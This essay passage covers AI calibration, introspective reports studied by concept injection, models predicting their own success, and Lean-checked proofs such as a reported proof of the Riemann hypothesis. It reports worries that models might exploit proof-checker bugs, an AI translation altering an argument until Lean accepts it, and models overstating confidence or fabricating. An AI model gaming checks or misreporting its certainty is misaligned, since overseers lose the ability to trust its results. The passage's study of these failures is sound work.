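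This kind of underconfidence is also a fault, and it can be large, but it is a safer one for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a test of whether models can match answers to the ages of the people who wrote them, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%. Three of the other five models did about as well as chance while reporting average confidence between 73% and 88%, and a user who trusted the most confident model would have chosen badly.

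A more accurate model's confidence is also not always a better guide to whether it is right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 somewhat older models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their confidence by squared error. Despite reasonable accuracy, five models scored worse than random guessing with a constant 25% confidence. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports a worse result for four families of smaller open models, which were most confident when they were making things up. Their correct answers had higher confidence than their fabricated ones in only about a third of comparisons.

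A good record can never justify a confidence of exactly 100%. If a system has given 300 independent answers with complete confidence and all were right, we can conclude, at the usual 95% level, that its error rate on such questions is below about 1%. To get the limit down to one in a million, we would need about three million answers without a mistake. Even then, the limit would apply only to questions like those in the test. It would not cover a sentence like L, or questions asked just after a change in the type of document the system reads.

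### Reports about what is going on inside

A system's stated confidence can be well calibrated to its answers but describe its internal state poorly. Suppose a system says it is 95% confident in its answers, and 95% of them are right, but every internal measure of its confidence is close to 60%.

To test a system's claims about its internal states, researchers need to know what state it is in, so they can change the state themselves. In concept injection, they find a pattern of internal activity that represents some concept, add it to the model's activity during an unrelated task, and ask the model what it notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used this method and found that models can answer accurately in some circumstances. It also warns that models never face this artificial situation in normal use.

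According to the summary in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), when a concept was injected, the models sometimes reported that something unusual had happened and occasionally named the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, the models already in public use never reported one. So if such a model reports an injection, there probably was one, but we learn much less when it reports nothing unusual, because it misses many injections.

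Researchers disagree about what the successful reports show. A model might detect only that something is odd, without access to its own states as such. Studies cited in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* found that models can't reliably tell a change in their internal activity from a change in their input. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that models' answers and internal activity carry information about which concept the researchers injected, so under some prompts the models detect more than oddness. But this doesn't require a separate process that monitors the model's states, because the injected pattern may persist until later processing uses it to answer the question.

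*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out four conditions for counting a report as introspective:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report.
- This dependence is internal, so the model isn't just inferring its state from strange text it has already produced.
- The model represents the state as its own state, and doesn't merely translate it into words.

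In its experiments, the researchers kept the visible text fixed, disturbed the model's internal activity at one position or none, and asked the model whether and where a disturbance had occurred. They also interfered with particular components and found some that affect whether the model reports a disturbance and some that affect which position it names. This is good evidence for the second condition.

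Training a model to describe itself accurately may not be enough to meet that condition. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) examined models' reports about simple internal signals, such as the activity of a single neuron. After ordinary training, the models relied on clues that usually accompanied the signal, a fault called causal bypass. For example, if a neuron is usually active on French text, a model can report its activity correctly by detecting French, but the report will be wrong if someone switches the neuron off. Training models on signals that the researchers had altered made the reports more accurate, especially on unfamiliar data.

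If an ideal reasoner with outer reflection changed its credence, its report would change too. With language models, we have to establish this link between internal state and report by experiment, and for confidence it is often weak. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their next-word probabilities distinguishes right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does, so the stated confidence leaves out most of the useful information inside the model.

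### Predictions about its own behaviour

We can check an AI system's prediction that it will solve a problem by letting it try. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it rated its chance of settling at 50% or higher. It gave a probability for each and then tried to prove or disprove them. The researchers excluded 13 entries because someone had already solved them or the statement was faulty, which left 87.

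| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's stated chances imply about 54 solutions, and it found 9. Settling nine open conjectures is remarkable, but the model was far too optimistic. Its average squared error was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every conjecture a 50% chance.

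Part of the gap may arise because the model chose conjectures that it rated highly, and any imperfect rating method will overrate many of the items it puts at the top. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Khaitan and colleagues describe a repeated mistake in which the model found a plausible way to reduce a conjecture to something simpler and treated this as a full proof. The only conjecture it rated at 90% reduced to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

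The ratings were still useful for deciding what to try first. When one solved and one unsolved conjecture were compared at random, the solved one had the higher rating about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70.

Using the ratings this way would make them affect the outcome, as with the robot's motor. If researchers gave the model time only for the conjectures it rated highly, it would never attempt the others, and its low ratings would come true. We couldn't then find out which of those it could have solved. In the experiment the model attempted everything on the list, so we can learn how good its ratings were.

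AI systems also commonly promise to do better, which is a prediction about their own behavior. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, had eight models write new trick questions under certain rules. When a question failed, the model explained what had gone wrong, wrote advice for itself and tried again. In 97 of 120 cases (81%), the new attempt failed for the same reason. Models newer than those from 2025 may do better, but the experiment shows that a system's correct description of its mistake is weak evidence that it won't repeat it.

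### What a checked proof adds

When an AI system makes a mathematical claim, we can sometimes ignore its confidence and check its proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

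Eight days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret claims about Lean, had set out four questions to ask about such a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all of them within a day of the release:

1. **Is the formal statement correct?** The statement belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it carefully.
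2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Several checking programs accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A version of about 76,000 lines, released on November 25, passed six checkers.

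In the terms of the previous section, the argument goes from "there is a proof of x from these axioms" to x, and anyone with a large enough computer can check whether there is such a proof. Because the argument doesn't use "the reasoner is certain of x" as a premise, the result doesn't depend on how sure Claude was or on whether Claude can describe its own reasoning.

That test depends on the checking program being correct. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the small program that checks proofs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a slightly outdated version of a second checker also accepted it because of a separate bug. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated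 the kernel bug.

The developers then built a checker called con-leche, with a proof of its own reliability. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models had become good at finding bugs, and people worried that a model might exploit one when it couldn't find a real proof. Breitner had not seen a model do this unless someone asked it to. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) says the reliability proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a set-theoretic model, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction. The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable. Bugs could also remain in the software that runs con-leche, so the developers wrote a second version in a different programming language. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

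#### Whether the statement means what we think

No checker can confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. The blog post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it lets the numbers be 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because a proof of it will pass every check. This happened with one conjecture in Khaitan and colleagues' study. The researchers' version allowed a quantity to be 0, and when it was 0, an equation in the problem imposed no real condition. The model answered the question as written, and the researchers didn't count it as a solution.

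A person can read the whole statement of the Riemann hypothesis. It says that if the Riemann zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines what each condition does. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because the function is 0 at −2. The exception for 1 is there because the function is undefined at 1. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so it assigns one there, about −0.977. If that value were 0, the statement would be false without the exception, but since it isn't, the exception makes no difference. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* well before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit one.

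Other statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem whose 10,000-page proof Fallis used as an example of what mathematicians accept. The statement alone relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had found nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

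AI can help check that formal statements match the original conjectures. Khaitan and colleagues had one model translate each formal statement back into English and another compare the result with the original conjecture. This exposed errors in two earlier drafts, which the researchers corrected. But the comparison is itself a model's judgement, so how far to trust it depends on that model's record. Some of their proofs also assume known geometric facts, because Mathlib doesn't yet contain the theory needed to prove those facts.

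#### Written proofs and everything else

A checked proof may not support the written argument that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They say this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved. But someone reusing a step from the written version can't assume that Lean has checked it.

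A checked proof also doesn't necessarily help people understand why a theorem is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of several AI systems. The second draft ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove outright. Easwaran valued proofs that experts can follow without trusting the author. With the Lean proof, experts don't need to trust Alpöge or Claude, but for now most of them have to trust the checkers instead.

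Most of what AI systems claim to be certain of has no formal proof. When a contract expires, for example, depends on a document. Sánchez recommends asking for a "receipt" for such claims, a pointer to the specific evidence that someone else can look up without the system's help. A citation doesn't count until somebody has confirmed that the passage exists and supports the claim. A system's predictions about its own behaviour are harder to check because the evidence doesn't exist yet. We can look at how often similar predictions came true and limit the damage from a false one, for example by having a person approve the contract's renewal.
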